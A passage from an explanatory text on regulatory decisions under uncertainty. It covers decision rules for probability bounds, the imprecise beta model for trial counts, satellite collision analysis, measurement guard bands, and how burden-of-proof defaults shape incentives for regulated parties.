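Passing a car costs no more than failing it if p, the probability that the car is not clean, is at most 60/3,000, or 0.02. The inspector should therefore pass a car only if the probability that it is clean is at least 0.98.

Hurwicz's rule doesn't require a value for p. Failing the car costs $60 either way, while passing it costs nothing at best and $3,000 at worst. The weighted cost of passing is $3,000 × (1 − w), where w is the inspector's optimism weight, so it is at most $60 if w is at least 0.98. An inspector with a weight that high passes every car with a reading between 0.8 and 1.2, even one at 1.19, and an inspector with a lower weight fails them all.

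Niwitpong and colleagues themselves object to this result, because the rule gives the same decision whether a small part of the interval or nearly all of it lies above the limit. With a reading of 0.801, the true level is between 0.601 and 1.001, and they think such a car should pass. It does pass under a uniform distribution, because only 0.001 of the interval's 0.4 length lies above the limit, which gives a probability of 0.0025. By the same calculation, cars pass with readings up to 0.808, where 2% of the interval lies above the limit.

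This objection conflicts with the axioms of Arrow and Hurwicz, under which only the ends matter. If the inspector knows nothing beyond the bounds, the length of the part above the limit is not evidence of its probability. The intuition that the car should pass probably comes from a belief that large errors are rare. An inspector with grounds for that belief can add them to the evidence. If calibration records showed that 98% of errors were no larger than 0.1, the upper exceedance probability would be at most 0.02 for any reading up to 0.9, and those cars would comply without a decision rule.

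The two rules disagree only on readings between 0.8 and 0.808, a fiftieth of the undecided range, which pass under the uniform distribution. The costs affect the result far more. If a polluting car did $120 of damage, the tolerated probability would be 0.5, and the uniform distribution would pass readings up to 1.0. The $3,000 figure is hard to defend for a car barely over the limit, since a level of 1.001 can hardly do much more harm than one of 0.999.

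Niwitpong and colleagues also consider a case where the error follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.175. A car passes if its reading is so far below the limit that the probability of an error large enough to hide a violation is at most 2%. They set the required margin at 2.3 standard deviations, or about 0.4, and conclude that readings up to 0.6 should pass. But 2.3 standard deviations leave only about 1% in the tail. The right figure for 2% is about 2.05, which makes the margin 0.36 and the cut-off 0.64.

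Even the corrected cut-off is much stricter than 0.8. A car with a reading of 0.7 is certainly clean in the interval version but fails in this one, because the two versions interpret "15 to 20%" differently. In the interval version, 20% is the largest possible error, while a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.175 puts about a quarter of all errors beyond 0.2. If 20% meant two standard deviations, the cut-off would be 0.79. For this test, finding out what the stated accuracy means would matter more than choosing between Hurwicz's rule and the uniform distribution.

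### The confidence index

Dubois and Guyonnet's confidence index combines the two bounds on the probability of staying below the limit in the drinking-water case, 62% and 100%, into one figure. They chose an optimism weight of 1/3 because they reasoned that a risk-averse public would want the pessimistic bound to count for more, but would not want the optimistic bound ignored.

The index mixes *quantiles*, the general name for levels such as the 90th percentile. At each probability, the p-box gives a lowest and a highest possible quantile of the cancer risk. The index uses the weighted average of the two:

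mixed quantile = w × lowest quantile + (1 − w) × highest quantile

With a weight of 1/3, this is the point two-thirds of the way from the lowest to the highest. Repeating the step at every probability produces a single curve between the two edges of the p-box. The curve gives an 80% probability that the risk is below the limit of 1 in 100,000.

Averaging the two probabilities at the limit directly, with the same weights, would give a lower result of about 75% (1/3 × 100% + 2/3 × 62%). Dubois and Guyonnet describe their weights as applying to the optimistic and pessimistic probability bounds, which fits this calculation better than the one they carried out. A regulator who requires 78% confidence would accept the water on their calculation and reject it on this one, even though the evidence and the optimism weight are the same.

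The same conflict arises for the well. Its 90th percentile is between 7 and 12. Weighting these two quantile bounds equally gives 9.5, which is below the limit, so the well stays open. Weighting the probability bounds equally gives 0.125, so the well closes. The two methods give different decisions for every optimism weight from 0.4 up to, but not including, 2/3.

Dubois and Guyonnet prefer mixing quantiles to mixing probabilities because they consider a moderate spread more faithful to the evidence. Both methods produce distributions with the same average. But if the evidence consists of a single interval, mixing the probabilities puts all the probability on its two ends, while mixing the quantiles gives one value inside it.

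For a pass-or-fail decision, however, a single value can hide the risk entirely. In the exhaust test, an optimism weight of 1/3 would add about 0.067 to each reading. Every reading up to 0.93 would then count as below the limit with a confidence index of 100%, even though almost a third of the interval at 0.93 lies above the limit. Under Hurwicz's rule, a car with that reading fails unless the weight is at least 0.98, because the rule averages costs and a wrong pass costs 50 times as much as retuning.

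The choice between the two methods should depend on how the harm arises. If all that matters is whether the quantity exceeds the limit, averaging the losses amounts to mixing the two probabilities. The general form of Hurwicz's rule in Denœux's review gives the same result. Mixing quantiles makes more sense if the harm grows in proportion to the quantity. The drinking-water model assumes that cancer risk is proportional to dose, which gives Dubois and Guyonnet some support. But they ask the decision maker whether the risk is below 1 in 100,000, and 75% seems the better answer to that question.

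They borrowed the name of the index from weather forecasting, partly because "confidence" has positive connotations. The name could mislead a reader who mistakes the 80% for an observed frequency. With the same evidence, the index would be 62% at an optimism weight of 0 and 100% at a weight of 1.

### Does the arbitrary number come back?

An optimism weight picks one probability between the bounds without support from the evidence, which seems to undo the advantage of using bounds. Troffaes calls any such choice "necessarily arbitrary", and in his coin example a small change in the chosen probability can change which bet is best.

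Dubois and Guyonnet accept that the weight is subjective. They reply that it enters at the last step, after a calculation that adds no guesses to the evidence, and that the decision maker sees the index next to both bounds. Anybody who finds the gap between the bounds too wide can still ask for more measurements. In an ordinary Monte Carlo simulation, the guesses go in at the start and can no longer be seen in the result.

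In the drinking-water assessment, the ordinary simulation gave a 5% probability of exceeding the limit, where the bounds were 0 and 38%. A weighted average of those bounds equals 5% when the favourable bound gets a weight of about 0.87. The simulation's triangular distributions and assumption of independence therefore had the same effect as a decision maker choosing that optimism weight. A regulator would find it hard to announce such a weight in public, but it goes unnoticed in a simulation. Dubois and Guyonnet suggest this comparison as a way to check whether the input distributions were optimistic, but caution that the simulation's artificially narrow spread can distort it.

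Their reply is less convincing about the weight of 1/3. Risk aversion is a reason to choose a weight below 1/2, but it would justify 0.1 or 0.4 just as well. Someone who has already seen the bounds can also pick the weight that produces the decision they want, so openness is of little use unless they have to commit to a weight beforehand. The seemingly technical choice between mixing quantiles and mixing probabilities, which moved the result from 80% to 75%, can also decide the case.

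An analyst who mixes probabilities can leave the weight to others and report the value at which the decision changes:

break-even weight = (upper bound − tolerated probability) ÷ (upper bound − lower bound)

For the well, this is 0.10 ÷ 0.15, or 2/3. For the drinking water, at a tolerated probability of 0.10, it is 0.28 ÷ 0.38, or about 0.74. A regulator who accepts the water must therefore give the favourable bound almost three times as much weight as the unfavourable one.

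## How much more evidence would settle the case, and when is it better to change the system?

An operator can try to change the bounds instead of settling an undecided case with a decision rule. More evidence narrows the gap between the bounds, while a safeguard or a redesign lowers them. The operator of the well, for example, could pay a laboratory to analyse more samples or could install a filter.

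### Counting trials

Evidence often consists of a number of trials and a number of failures. Suppose a safety valve has to open on demand, and the tolerated probability of failure is 1 in 10,000 per demand. After n trials with k failures, Walley's *imprecise beta model* gives these bounds on the probability that the next trial fails:

lower probability = k ÷ (n + s)

upper probability = (k + s) ÷ (n + s)

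The model in effect adds s trials with unknown results. Counting them all as successes gives the lower bound, and counting them all as failures gives the upper bound, so the bounds are 0 and 1 before the first real trial. Analysts usually set s to 2, which gives the following verdicts.

| Failures so far | Violate | Undecided | Comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | up to 19,997 trials | from 19,998 trials |
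| 1 | up to 9,997 trials | 9,998 to 29,997 trials | from 29,998 trials |
| 2 | up to 19,997 trials | 19,998 to 39,997 trials | from 39,998 trials |

New trials can shift these bounds as well as narrow them, so a verdict of "comply" or "violate" can change. A valve that complies after 20,000 successful trials becomes undecided if it fails on the next one. A valve that fails on trial 5,000 is in violation, but complies if the next 24,998 trials all succeed. A "violate" verdict based on a single failure is especially weak. A valve whose true failure probability is half the tolerated probability has a 39% chance of failing within the first 9,997 trials and receiving that verdict.

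The required number of trials also depends on s. With no failures, the valve complies after 9,999 trials if s is 1 and after 99,990 if s is 10. In *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models*, Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013) consider an s of 2 too low for events that have not yet occurred. Their example is a system with four redundant components and 36 recorded failure events, none of which involved three components at once. The engineers' initial upper bound for such a triple failure is 0.015 per event. After the 36 events, it drops to about 0.003 if s is 10, but below 0.001 if s is 2, which they find much too fast. They suggest asking the engineers how many single failures in a row would make them halve their upper bound for multiple failures, and using the answer as the upper value of s.

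### Why a confidence bound is not a belief

Classical statistics gives a different number of trials. A 95% upper confidence bound falls to 1 in 10,000 after 29,956 trials without a failure, because that is the smallest n for which (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ is at most 0.05. A valve whose failure probability is exactly 1 in 10,000 would have only a 5% chance of getting through that many trials without failing, and about a 13.5% chance of getting through 19,998.

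The 95% describes how often the method works when many testers use it on many valves. It is not the probability that this valve is below the bound, and someone who has just seen rust on the valve would have good reason to think that probability is lower. Walley (2002) divides theories of statistical inference into those that have this repeated-sampling interpretation and those that satisfy the *likelihood principle*, under which conclusions depend on the results of a test but not on how the tester planned to end it.

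Suppose the valve fails once, on the last of 30,000 trials. If the tester had planned to run 30,000 trials, the 95% upper bound is about 0.00016 and the valve does not pass. With the same results but a plan to stop at the first failure, the bound is just under 0.0001 and the valve passes. The imprecise beta model uses only k and n, so its upper bound under either plan is 3 ÷ 30,002, also just under 0.0001.

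The two approaches are nevertheless related, because Walley's model with s = 1 can reproduce a standard type of confidence interval, as De Cooman (2014) points out. The model contains a set of distributions for the valve's failure probability. After n trials without a failure, the least favourable distribution has an average of 1 ÷ (n + 1), which falls to 0.0001 after 9,999 trials. Its 95th percentile falls to 0.0001 only after 29,956 trials. If a regulator specifies "1 in 10,000" without saying whether the limit applies to the average or the 95th percentile, the number of trials required could differ by a factor of about three.

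### Events without precedent

With no failures on record, the lower bound is 0 ÷ (n + s), which is zero for every n. Zero is never above the tolerated probability, so the record alone can't show a violation, and the verdict can only be comply or undecided. This applies both to a valve after 15,000 successful trials and to a new design that nobody has tested.

To raise the lower bound above zero, the analyst needs other evidence, such as failure records for the individual parts or expert judgment. The plant that needs both of its cooling pumps, for example, overheats with a probability of at least 0.01 a year even if no such plant has ever overheated, because each pump alone fails that often. In the example with four components, where no recorded event involved all four, the analysis depends on expert judgment. Troffaes and colleagues start from an expected value of 0.005 for this and, with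 s between 1 and 10, obtain bounds of 0.00014 and 0.0011. If they let the initial value range from 0 to 0.005, the lower bound is zero. At a tolerated probability of 1 in 10,000, the first calculation gives "violate" and the second "undecided", only because the initial judgments differ.

Missing events can also make an upper bound too low. Tindemans and Strbac (2013), in *Robust estimation of risks from small samples*, drew samples of 50 values from a distribution in which most values are small but 1% are extreme, and used each sample to estimate the average. In 10,000 repetitions, two standard kinds of 95% interval contained the true average only about 70% of the time. A sample of 50 has a 60% chance of including none of the extreme values, and the standard methods then make no allowance for them. Tindemans and Strbac propose a method that adds one unknown observation, which may lie anywhere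 in the possible range. Its intervals contained the true average 98.8% of the time, but their typical upper limit was about twice as high, 5.4 instead of 2.6.

### When testing would take too long

When the tolerated probability is very low, the required number of trials is too large to run. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider flight software that is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure on a ten-hour mission. At that rate, the average time to a failure would be ten billion hours, or about 1.14 million years. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut this to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli expect budgets to allow for ten copies at most.

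Programmers normally repair each fault they find, so Butler and Finelli also examine models that extrapolate from past repairs. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years. Having several separately written programs vote on the answer doesn't solve the problem either, because the low failure rate claimed for them assumes that they fail independently, and no feasible experiment can confirm that at such low rates.

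Slow systems are an exception. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected time to a failure drops to 1.3 years. Butler and Finelli consider this optimistic, because slow systems usually need longer for each input and somebody also has to check the answers.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, likewise find that the reliability required of critical software is often near or beyond the limit of what engineers can achieve, and more often near or beyond the limit of what they can demonstrate. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of the international standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, most strongly for systems at the highest safety level, but another part acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

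Ashmore (2014) is somewhat more hopeful, arguing in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. That doesn't contradict Butler and Finelli, whose calculation concerns extremely low failure rates. A patient tester can show that software meets a requirement of 1 in 10,000, but not 1 in a billion.

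### Changing the system

A safeguard can settle an undecided case without new evidence to resolve the uncertainty. The well is undecided because the interval [7, 12] crosses its limit of 10. A filter that removes a fifth of the pollutant lowers this interval to [5.6, 9.6], which is entirely below the limit. The interval [11, 15], with a mass of 0.05, becomes [8.8, 12] and crosses the limit. The exceedance probability is therefore between 0 and 0.05, so the well complies if the tolerated probability is 0.10.

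The operator now needs evidence about the filter, which may be easier to get. The operator only has to know that the filter removes at least a sixth of the pollutant, since that brings 12 down to 10. The well still complies if the filter is out of order on 5% of days, because even in the worst case, where all of those days are among the ones assigned to [7, 12], the upper bound rises only to 0.10.

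For the safety valve, the equivalent is a backup valve. If the backup opens in at least nine out of ten cases in which the first valve fails, the first valve only has to meet a limit of 1 in 1,000, which takes 1,998 successful trials instead of 19,998. By the same formula, 18 successful trials are enough for the backup, but they must be trials in which the first valve has failed, because whatever jams the first may also jam the second. If the first valve fails once in 1,000 trials, collecting 18 such failures takes about 18,000 trials, which removes most of the saving. Engineers can avoid this by jamming the first valve on purpose, if the staged failures resemble real ones.

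Changing a system can also make the old evidence useless. Strictly speaking, a repaired valve is a new valve with no trials behind it, so its bounds are 0 and 1 again. Suppose the original valve fails for the first time on trial 5,000. It then needs another 24,998 successful trials to comply if the engineers leave it as it is, but only 19,998 if they repair it, so repairing it is quicker. If the first failure comes on trial 15,000 instead, the unrepaired valve needs only 14,998 more, and leaving it as it is becomes quicker. Both comparisons assume that the valve passes all its remaining trials, which is more likely for the repaired one if the repair works.

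### When is evidence worth its cost?

Evidence is worth collecting only if some possible result would change what the operator does. More precise measurements on the days assigned to [2, 6] would not change the verdict on the well. A *sensitivity analysis*, which calculates how much each input contributes to the gap between the bounds, can show which input to study first.

Evidence is worth no more than the loss it might prevent. Suppose the filter costs $20,000 and a laboratory can find out for $5,000 how much of the mass on [7, 12] lies above the limit. If the analysis shows compliance, the operator saves the cost of the filter. Otherwise the operator has to buy the filter anyway and has lost $5,000. Starting with the analysis is cheaper on average if the chance that it shows compliance is more than 5,000 ÷ 20,000, or one in four. The bounds don't give this chance, so the operator has to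 estimate it, but only well enough to tell whether it is above one in four.

For the valve, the chance of a useful result depends on how far the true failure probability is below the tolerated one. If it is a tenth of the tolerated probability, the valve has an 82% chance of completing 19,998 trials without a failure. If it is half, the chance is only 37%, and the tester will probably have to continue. Allowing for failures along the way, the typical number of trials needed to show compliance is roughly:

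s ÷ (tolerated probability − true probability)

With s = 2, this gives about 22,000 trials for a valve at a tenth of the tolerated probability, 40,000 at half and 200,000 at nine-tenths. An operator who suspects the system is only just good enough should therefore consider improving it before paying for a long test.

### Deadlines and satellites

A deadline limits the possible responses. If the laboratory analysis takes three months and installing the filter takes two, an operator with four months can't do one after the other. The operator can order the filter immediately, or start both and cancel the filter if the analysis shows compliance.

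Satellite operators face such deadlines when another object is about to pass close by. In the days before the encounter, they receive a series of messages with new estimates of the miss distance and its uncertainty, which they use to calculate a collision probability. The European Space Agency (ESA) relies on the latest message and usually decides one day before the encounter whether to move the satellite. For satellites in low orbit, a threshold of 1 in 10,000 removes about 90% of the risk and requires one to three manoeuvres a year.

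Sanchez, Vasile and colleagues (2024), in *Treatment of Epistemic Uncertainty in Conjunction Analysis with Dempster-Shafer Theory*, use the whole series of messages instead. Five numbers determine the collision probability: two for the miss distance and three for its uncertainty. For each of them, they treat the values in the messages as a sample from an unknown distribution and draw a band around the sample's cumulative curve. With n messages, the band extends this far above and below the curve:

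√(ln(2 ÷ δ) ÷ 2n)

δ is the accepted chance that the true curve leaves the band. They set it to 0.5, so with ten messages the band extends 0.26 in each direction and has only a 50% guarantee of containing the true curve. They then fit p-boxes to the bands and divide the p-boxes into intervals, each with a probability mass.

The result is a belief and a plausibility for the claim that the collision probability is above 1 in 10,000. These are not bounds on the collision probability itself. The recommended action depends on the plausibility, the gap between belief and plausibility, and the time left.

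| Time left | Claim not plausible | Plausible, small gap | Plausible, large gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 5 days | measure again | measure again | measure again |
| 3 to 5 days | no manoeuvre yet; time for more measurements | prepare a manoeuvre but wait | measure again |
| 3 days or less | no action | manoeuvre | manoeuvre recommended |

The method uses a cautious standard for plausibility. Its main test divided the evidence into 243 combinations of intervals, and one combination was enough for an outcome to count as plausible. The gap between belief and plausibility counts as large if the area between their curves is at least 10% of its maximum.

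Sanchez and colleagues first tried the method on four real encounters. In two of them, the messages were consistent enough for a clear recommendation, one for a manoeuvre and one for no action, and both matched ESA's decisions. The other two ended in the bottom right cell of the table despite very different evidence. In one, the plausibility was below 0.2 and the belief was zero, and ESA had taken no action. In the other, the plausibility was close to 1, and the French space agency had moved its satellite. An operator could not have distinguished these two cases by the gap alone and would have had to look at the curves.

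They also applied the method to 36,072 encounters of SWARM-A, an ESA research satellite, between 2015 and 2022. ESA had examined 20 of these more closely and moved the satellite twice. Using all the messages, the method also clearly recommended two manoeuvres, but it classed another 293 encounters as uncertain. Waiting for later messages did not reduce the share of uncertain cases, which rose from 0.5% three days before the encounter to 0.8% at the last message. Sanchez and colleagues attribute the rise to growing disagreement among the messages.

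The match with ESA's two manoeuvres depends on the threshold above which the method counts a gap as large. Raising that threshold from 10% of the maximum to 50% increases the number of clear recommendations from 2 to 141, and raising it to 80% gives 220. The clear and uncertain encounters add up to 295 at all three thresholds, so the choice only changes their labels. An operator who followed the table literally would have moved the satellite in all 295, or about 37 times a year. Sanchez and colleagues instead treat the uncertain cases as a reason to inspect the curves or take more measurements if there is still time. They could not check which warnings were justified, because the available databases contain few or no encounters with a proven high risk.

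## Who loses when neither compliance nor violation can be shown?

The operator of an undecided system may have no time for more tests and no money for a safeguard. Legislators can settle such cases in advance by placing the *burden of proof* on one side. An undecided case then counts as a pass if the authority has to prove a violation, and as a fail if the operator has to prove compliance.

The well in the running example is undecided at a tolerated probability of 0.10. It stays open if the authority has the burden of proof and closes if the operator has it. The best-case and worst-case rules, respectively, lead to the same decisions, because the authority needs a high enough lower bound to prove a violation and the operator needs a low enough upper bound to prove compliance. But a legal default applies to every case, so nobody can choose it after seeing the bounds.

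### One reading and one limit

Rules on measurement, food and air quality mostly compare a measured value with a limit, allowing for measurement uncertainty, and rarely involve two probabilities. Suppose the limit for a substance is 50, and a laboratory reports 48 with an uncertainty of 4. The true value is then probably between 44 and 52. A range entirely at or below 50 would show compliance, and a range entirely above 50 would show a violation. This range includes values on both sides of the limit, so it shows neither.

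The three outcomes are the same as for probability bounds because both methods compare a range with a single number. The method for probability bounds compares a range of probabilities with the tolerated probability, while the method for measurements compares a range of values of the quantity with the limit value.

Cases can be undecided for different reasons. Laboratories usually report the *expanded uncertainty*, which is twice the standard deviation of the measurement and gives a range that contains the true value with a probability of about 95%. The EU's rules on testing food for PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals, use this definition and are published on EUR-Lex. In the example, the standard deviation is 2, and if the errors follow a bell curve, the probability that the true value is above 50 is about 16%. This is a single probability, not a range between a lower and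 an upper bound. The case is still undecided because the rule requires strong evidence for either answer, such as a probability of 95%, and the probability of compliance is only 84%.

Someone who does not know the shape of the error distribution would also have a gap between their lower and upper probability bounds. If they know only that the true value has a 95% probability of being between 44 and 52, the probability that it exceeds 50 could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

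### Guard bands

A *guard band* is a margin between the legal limit and the threshold for accepting or rejecting a result. The main reference is JCGM 106, a 2012 guide issued jointly by the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) and seven other bodies. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) still lists the 2012 edition on its web page *Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM)*.

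The guide describes two uses of the margin. In *guarded acceptance*, the highest acceptable reading is below the limit, which reduces the risk of accepting something that exceeds it. In *guarded rejection*, the highest acceptable reading is above the limit, which reduces the risk of rejecting something that complies. Each reduces one risk but increases the other. According to OIML, authorities often use guarded rejection when they want clear evidence before acting against somebody.

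Suppose the limit is 50, the uncertainty is 4, and the guard bands are as wide as the uncertainty. A supplier who must prove conformity needs a reading of 46 or less, so the supplier fails with a reading of 48. An inspector who must prove a violation needs a reading of more than 54, so the inspector can't act on that reading either.

Both rules appear in ISO 14253-1, an international standard for checking manufactured parts and measuring equipment. In ISO's *Geometrical product specifications (GPS)* (2017), readings that prove neither conformity nor nonconformity form an "uncertainty zone". They count as rejected when a supplier tries to verify conformity and as accepted when a customer tries to verify nonconformity.

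The OIML guide describes an older version of this standard, in which the guard band was two standard deviations wide and the risk of wrongly accepting a part was at most 2.3%. The current edition, which ISO confirmed in 2023, requires a probability of 95%. For a single limit and a bell curve, this reduces the guard band to about 1.65 standard deviations, or 3.3 in the example. The supplier now needs a reading of at most 46.7 and the customer one of at least 53.3, so a reading of 48 is still not enough to show compliance or violation.

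These rules can hurt a dealer who resells parts. With a reading of 48, the dealer can't return a part as defective or prove to the next customer that it conforms. ISO advises suppliers and customers to agree in advance on how to resolve such cases, and a dealer could use that agreement to demand proof of conformity on delivery.

### How wide should the margin be?

Several widths are in use. ILAC, an international association of bodies that accredit laboratories, published *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* in 2019. Its recognition arrangement passed to a successor in January 2026, according to UKAS's *Transition to the Global ACI MRA Mark* (2026). For a limit of 50 and an uncertainty of 4, the rules listed in the ILAC guidelines give the following results.

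| Rule | Highest accepted reading | Largest risk of the error it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Six standard deviations | 38 | wrong acceptance, less than 1 in a million |
| Three standard deviations | 44 | wrong acceptance, less than 0.16% |
| One expanded uncertainty | 46 | wrong acceptance, less than 2.5% |
| ISO 14253-1, 2017 edition | 46.7 | wrong acceptance, less than 5% |
| No guard band | 50 | wrong acceptance, up to 50% |
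| Guarded rejection | 54 | wrong rejection, less than 2.5% |

The risks apply to a single item whose reading is exactly at the cut-off. Guarded rejection carries a high risk of wrong acceptance, since an item with a reading of 53 passes even though it has about a 93% probability of exceeding the limit.

The rule without a guard band is called *simple acceptance*, or "shared risk" because both sides bear the consequences of wrong decisions. Under this rule, a reading of 48 passes.

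A laboratory can also leave the decision to its customer. ILAC describes a report with four possible results, in which 48 is a "conditional pass" and 52 would be a "conditional fail". The electronics manufacturer Rohde & Schwarz uses this scheme, and its *Decision Rule for making Statements of Conformity* (2021) gives the two middle results their own codes.

Speed limits show how the width depends on the certainty required. In an example from the OIML guide, a police radar has a standard deviation of 2% of the measured speed, and the police want to be at least 99.9% sure that a driver exceeded 100 km/h. For a bell curve, this means that the reading v must be at least 3.09 standard deviations above the limit:

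v − 3.09 × 0.02v = 100

The cut-off is about 107 km/h, so drivers measured between 100 and 107 km/h get no ticket. If the police required only a 95% probability of speeding, the cut-off would be about 103.4 km/h.

Another example in the guide is about nandrolone, a steroid that farmers may not use to make animals grow faster. Some animals produce it naturally, so the limit is 2.00 micrograms per litre instead of zero. A laboratory tests ten samples with a known amount of nandrolone near the limit and finds a standard deviation of 0.20. Because ten samples give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, the laboratory uses a factor of 1.83 instead of 1.65 and treats readings of 2.37 or more as suspect. A suspect sample then goes through a second test to confirm the result.

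Morello (2020), in *GUM-based Decisional Criteria to Make Decisions in Presence of Measurement Uncertainty*, criticises JCGM 106 as too complex for many users and too focused on products. He proposes simpler criteria that start from the probability that the quantity exceeds the limit. For the reading of 48, that probability is 16%, but this doesn't settle the case until somebody decides what probability is low enough. The OIML guide leaves the choice of limits and cut-offs to "business or policy decisions".

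### Undecided cases in law

The EU's rules on contaminants in food place the burden of proof on the authorities. Under *Commission Regulation (EC) No 333/2007*, which covers trace elements and substances that form during processing, an inspector rejects a lot only if it exceeds the maximum level "beyond reasonable doubt", after allowing for the expanded uncertainty. With a limit of 50 and an expanded uncertainty of 4, the result must be above 54 for the inspector to reject the lot. A lot with a result of 52 is probably over the limit, but the inspector can't reject it.

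Before the 2007 regulation, the European Commission (2004) had identified three obstacles to applying food limits uniformly: how laboratories round their results, how they treat uncertainty and whether they correct for *recovery*, the share of a substance that their method extracts. Recovery can matter more than the burden of proof. If a method extracts only 80% of a contaminant, a reading of 48 corresponds to a true level of about 60. A laboratory that corrects for this finds a clear violation, but without the correction the case is undecided. The regulation therefore requires a correction for recovery if the method includes an extraction step.

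Under section 107 of the American Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency classes an area as "attainment" if it meets a national air-quality standard, "nonattainment" if it doesn't, and "unclassifiable" if the available information doesn't show which. A state must draw up a plan to bring a nonattainment area into compliance, and new factories there face especially strict requirements. These rules don't apply to unclassifiable areas, so a lack of data benefits local industry. Unclassifiable areas instead fall under the same programme as attainment areas, which aims to keep the air from getting significantly worse.

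In the United States, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act forbids the Food and Drug Administration from approving a food additive if the data fail to establish that the proposed use will be safe. An additive with an undecided verdict therefore stays off the market, unlike a European food lot, which can remain on sale.

One reason for the difference may be that a company can test an additive before selling it, whereas rejecting a lot takes away goods somebody already produced. The company also controls most of the evidence about its additive. Without the burden of proof, it would have little reason to look for harmful effects.

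### Two meanings of "inconclusive"

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the EU on food risks, uses the word "inconclusive" in two ways. According to EFSA's *Inconclusive assessment*, the first is for cases in which assessors can't express their uncertainty in numbers at all, or think the probability of a conclusion could be anywhere between 0% and 100%. A safety valve that nobody has tested is an example, with bounds of 0 and 1.

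The second use arises when decision makers or the law require an *unqualified* conclusion, a yes or no without any mention of uncertainty, and the assessors are not certain enough to give one. They may still know a good deal. For example, they may be 93% sure that consumers' intake of a substance stays below a safe level. The assessment is then inconclusive if an unqualified "yes" requires 95% certainty, but the answer is yes if it requires 90%.

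EFSA calls the required level "practical certainty" and says decision makers should in principle set it, because the right level depends on the available options and their costs and benefits. This follows from the division of labour in *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018), where assessors characterise the uncertainty and decision makers determine how it should affect the decision. An assessor who chose between 90% and 95% would be deciding how cautious food policy should be.

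If an applicant has to prove safety, a product with a 93% probability of being safe and one with no data can both end up off the market. One modest study might raise the 93% to 95%, while the product with no data needs a research programme. A decision maker who reads only "inconclusive" can't tell the two apart. EFSA therefore wants the assessment report to document the basis for the word in every case. For the first use of the word, it also asks assessors to describe the main sources of uncertainty and avoid language suggesting they know more than they do.

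Neither meaning determines what happens after an inconclusive result. BSI's *Statistical methods guidelines for the evaluation of conformity with specified requirements* also doesn't cover how to act on one. A law or contract has to set the default separately.

### What each default rewards

When an undecided case counts as a pass, the regulated party gains from wide bounds. Suppose a factory's true emission level is 55, the limit is 50, and the authority needs a reading above the limit plus the uncertainty to show a violation. With an uncertainty of 4, the cut-off is 54, and about 69% of tests would reveal the violation. With an uncertainty of 10, the cut-off is 60, and only about 16% would. A factory that commissions its own tests would therefore benefit from choosing a less precise laboratory.

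If undecided cases pass, an owner could do better by leaving a safety valve untested. Without tests, the lower bound on the valve's probability of failure stays at zero, so the verdict can't be "violate". A single early failure in a test might produce that verdict.

When an undecided case counts as a fail, the regulated party gains from narrow bounds. This encourages better measurement, but also claims of precision that the measurements don't support. The following table shows the chance that a supplier's part passes if its reading must be below the limit of 50 by at least the stated uncertainty.

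| Uncertainty | True value 47 (complies) | True value 51 (violates) |
|---|---|---|
| 4, stated correctly | 31% | 0.6% |
| 4, stated as 2 | 69% | 7% |
| reduced to 2 by a better instrument | 84% | 0.1% |

A better instrument helps the supplier of the good part and makes the bad part less likely to pass. Understating the uncertainty also helps the supplier of the good part, but it makes the bad part about ten times as likely to pass. Understating it costs the supplier nothing, while a better instrument may be expensive.

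Analysts can make probability bounds too narrow without altering any measurements. For the plant with two cooling pumps, assuming that the failures are independent lowers the upper bound by a factor of 100. An operator who has to prove compliance has a strong incentive to make that assumption. If the authority has to prove a violation, the operator has no reason to find out whether the pumps share a power supply.

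Under simple acceptance, anybody just over the limit benefits from imprecise measurement. An item with a true value of 51 passes 31% of the time if the uncertainty is 4 and 42% of the time if it is 10. *LAB 48 Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), guidance from the British accreditation body UKAS, has an appendix on the problem with rules that ignore uncertainty.

### Remedies

Regulators can limit how much uncertainty a test may have. For verifying measuring instruments, an example in the OIML guide combines simple acceptance with an expanded uncertainty of at most one third of the largest permitted error. Suppose a scale is allowed an error of up to 3 grams but is off by 4. It would pass about 2% of the time if the test's expanded uncertainty were 1 gram, the maximum under this limit, and about 25% of the time if it were 3 grams. For systems that measure flowing liquids other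 than water, ILAC reports a stricter requirement that the uncertainty be below one fifth of the largest permitted error.

A cap needs a consequence for tests that exceed it, and ILAC reminds laboratories to specify what they will do in that case. If such a test doesn't count and an item without a valid test passes, the cap strengthens the incentive to measure badly. A regulator could instead require the operator to pay for a new test, or treat the missing result as a fail.

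Another remedy is to use the same guard band for everybody, whatever uncertainty a laboratory claims. The World Anti-Doping Agency did this in a 2014 rule that ILAC describes:

decision limit = threshold + 1.645 × largest acceptable standard uncertainty

The agency usually derives the largest acceptable standard uncertainty from the combined results of laboratories that take part in its external quality checks. If that uncertainty is 2 and the threshold is 50, the decision limit is about 53.3 for every laboratory. A laboratory can't move the limit by overstating or understating its own uncertainty. The disadvantage is that a more precise laboratory can't report violations at lower readings. A laboratory with a standard uncertainty of 1 could prove a violation at 51.7 with the same confidence, but it still can't report one unless the reading is above 53.3.

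Neither remedy is enough if a laboratory understates its uncertainty to get under a cap. Outsiders have to check the figure, for instance through proficiency tests, in which many laboratories measure the same sample. If a laboratory's results scatter more widely than its stated uncertainty allows, the stated figure is too low. Accreditation bodies oversee these tests and inspect how laboratories work.

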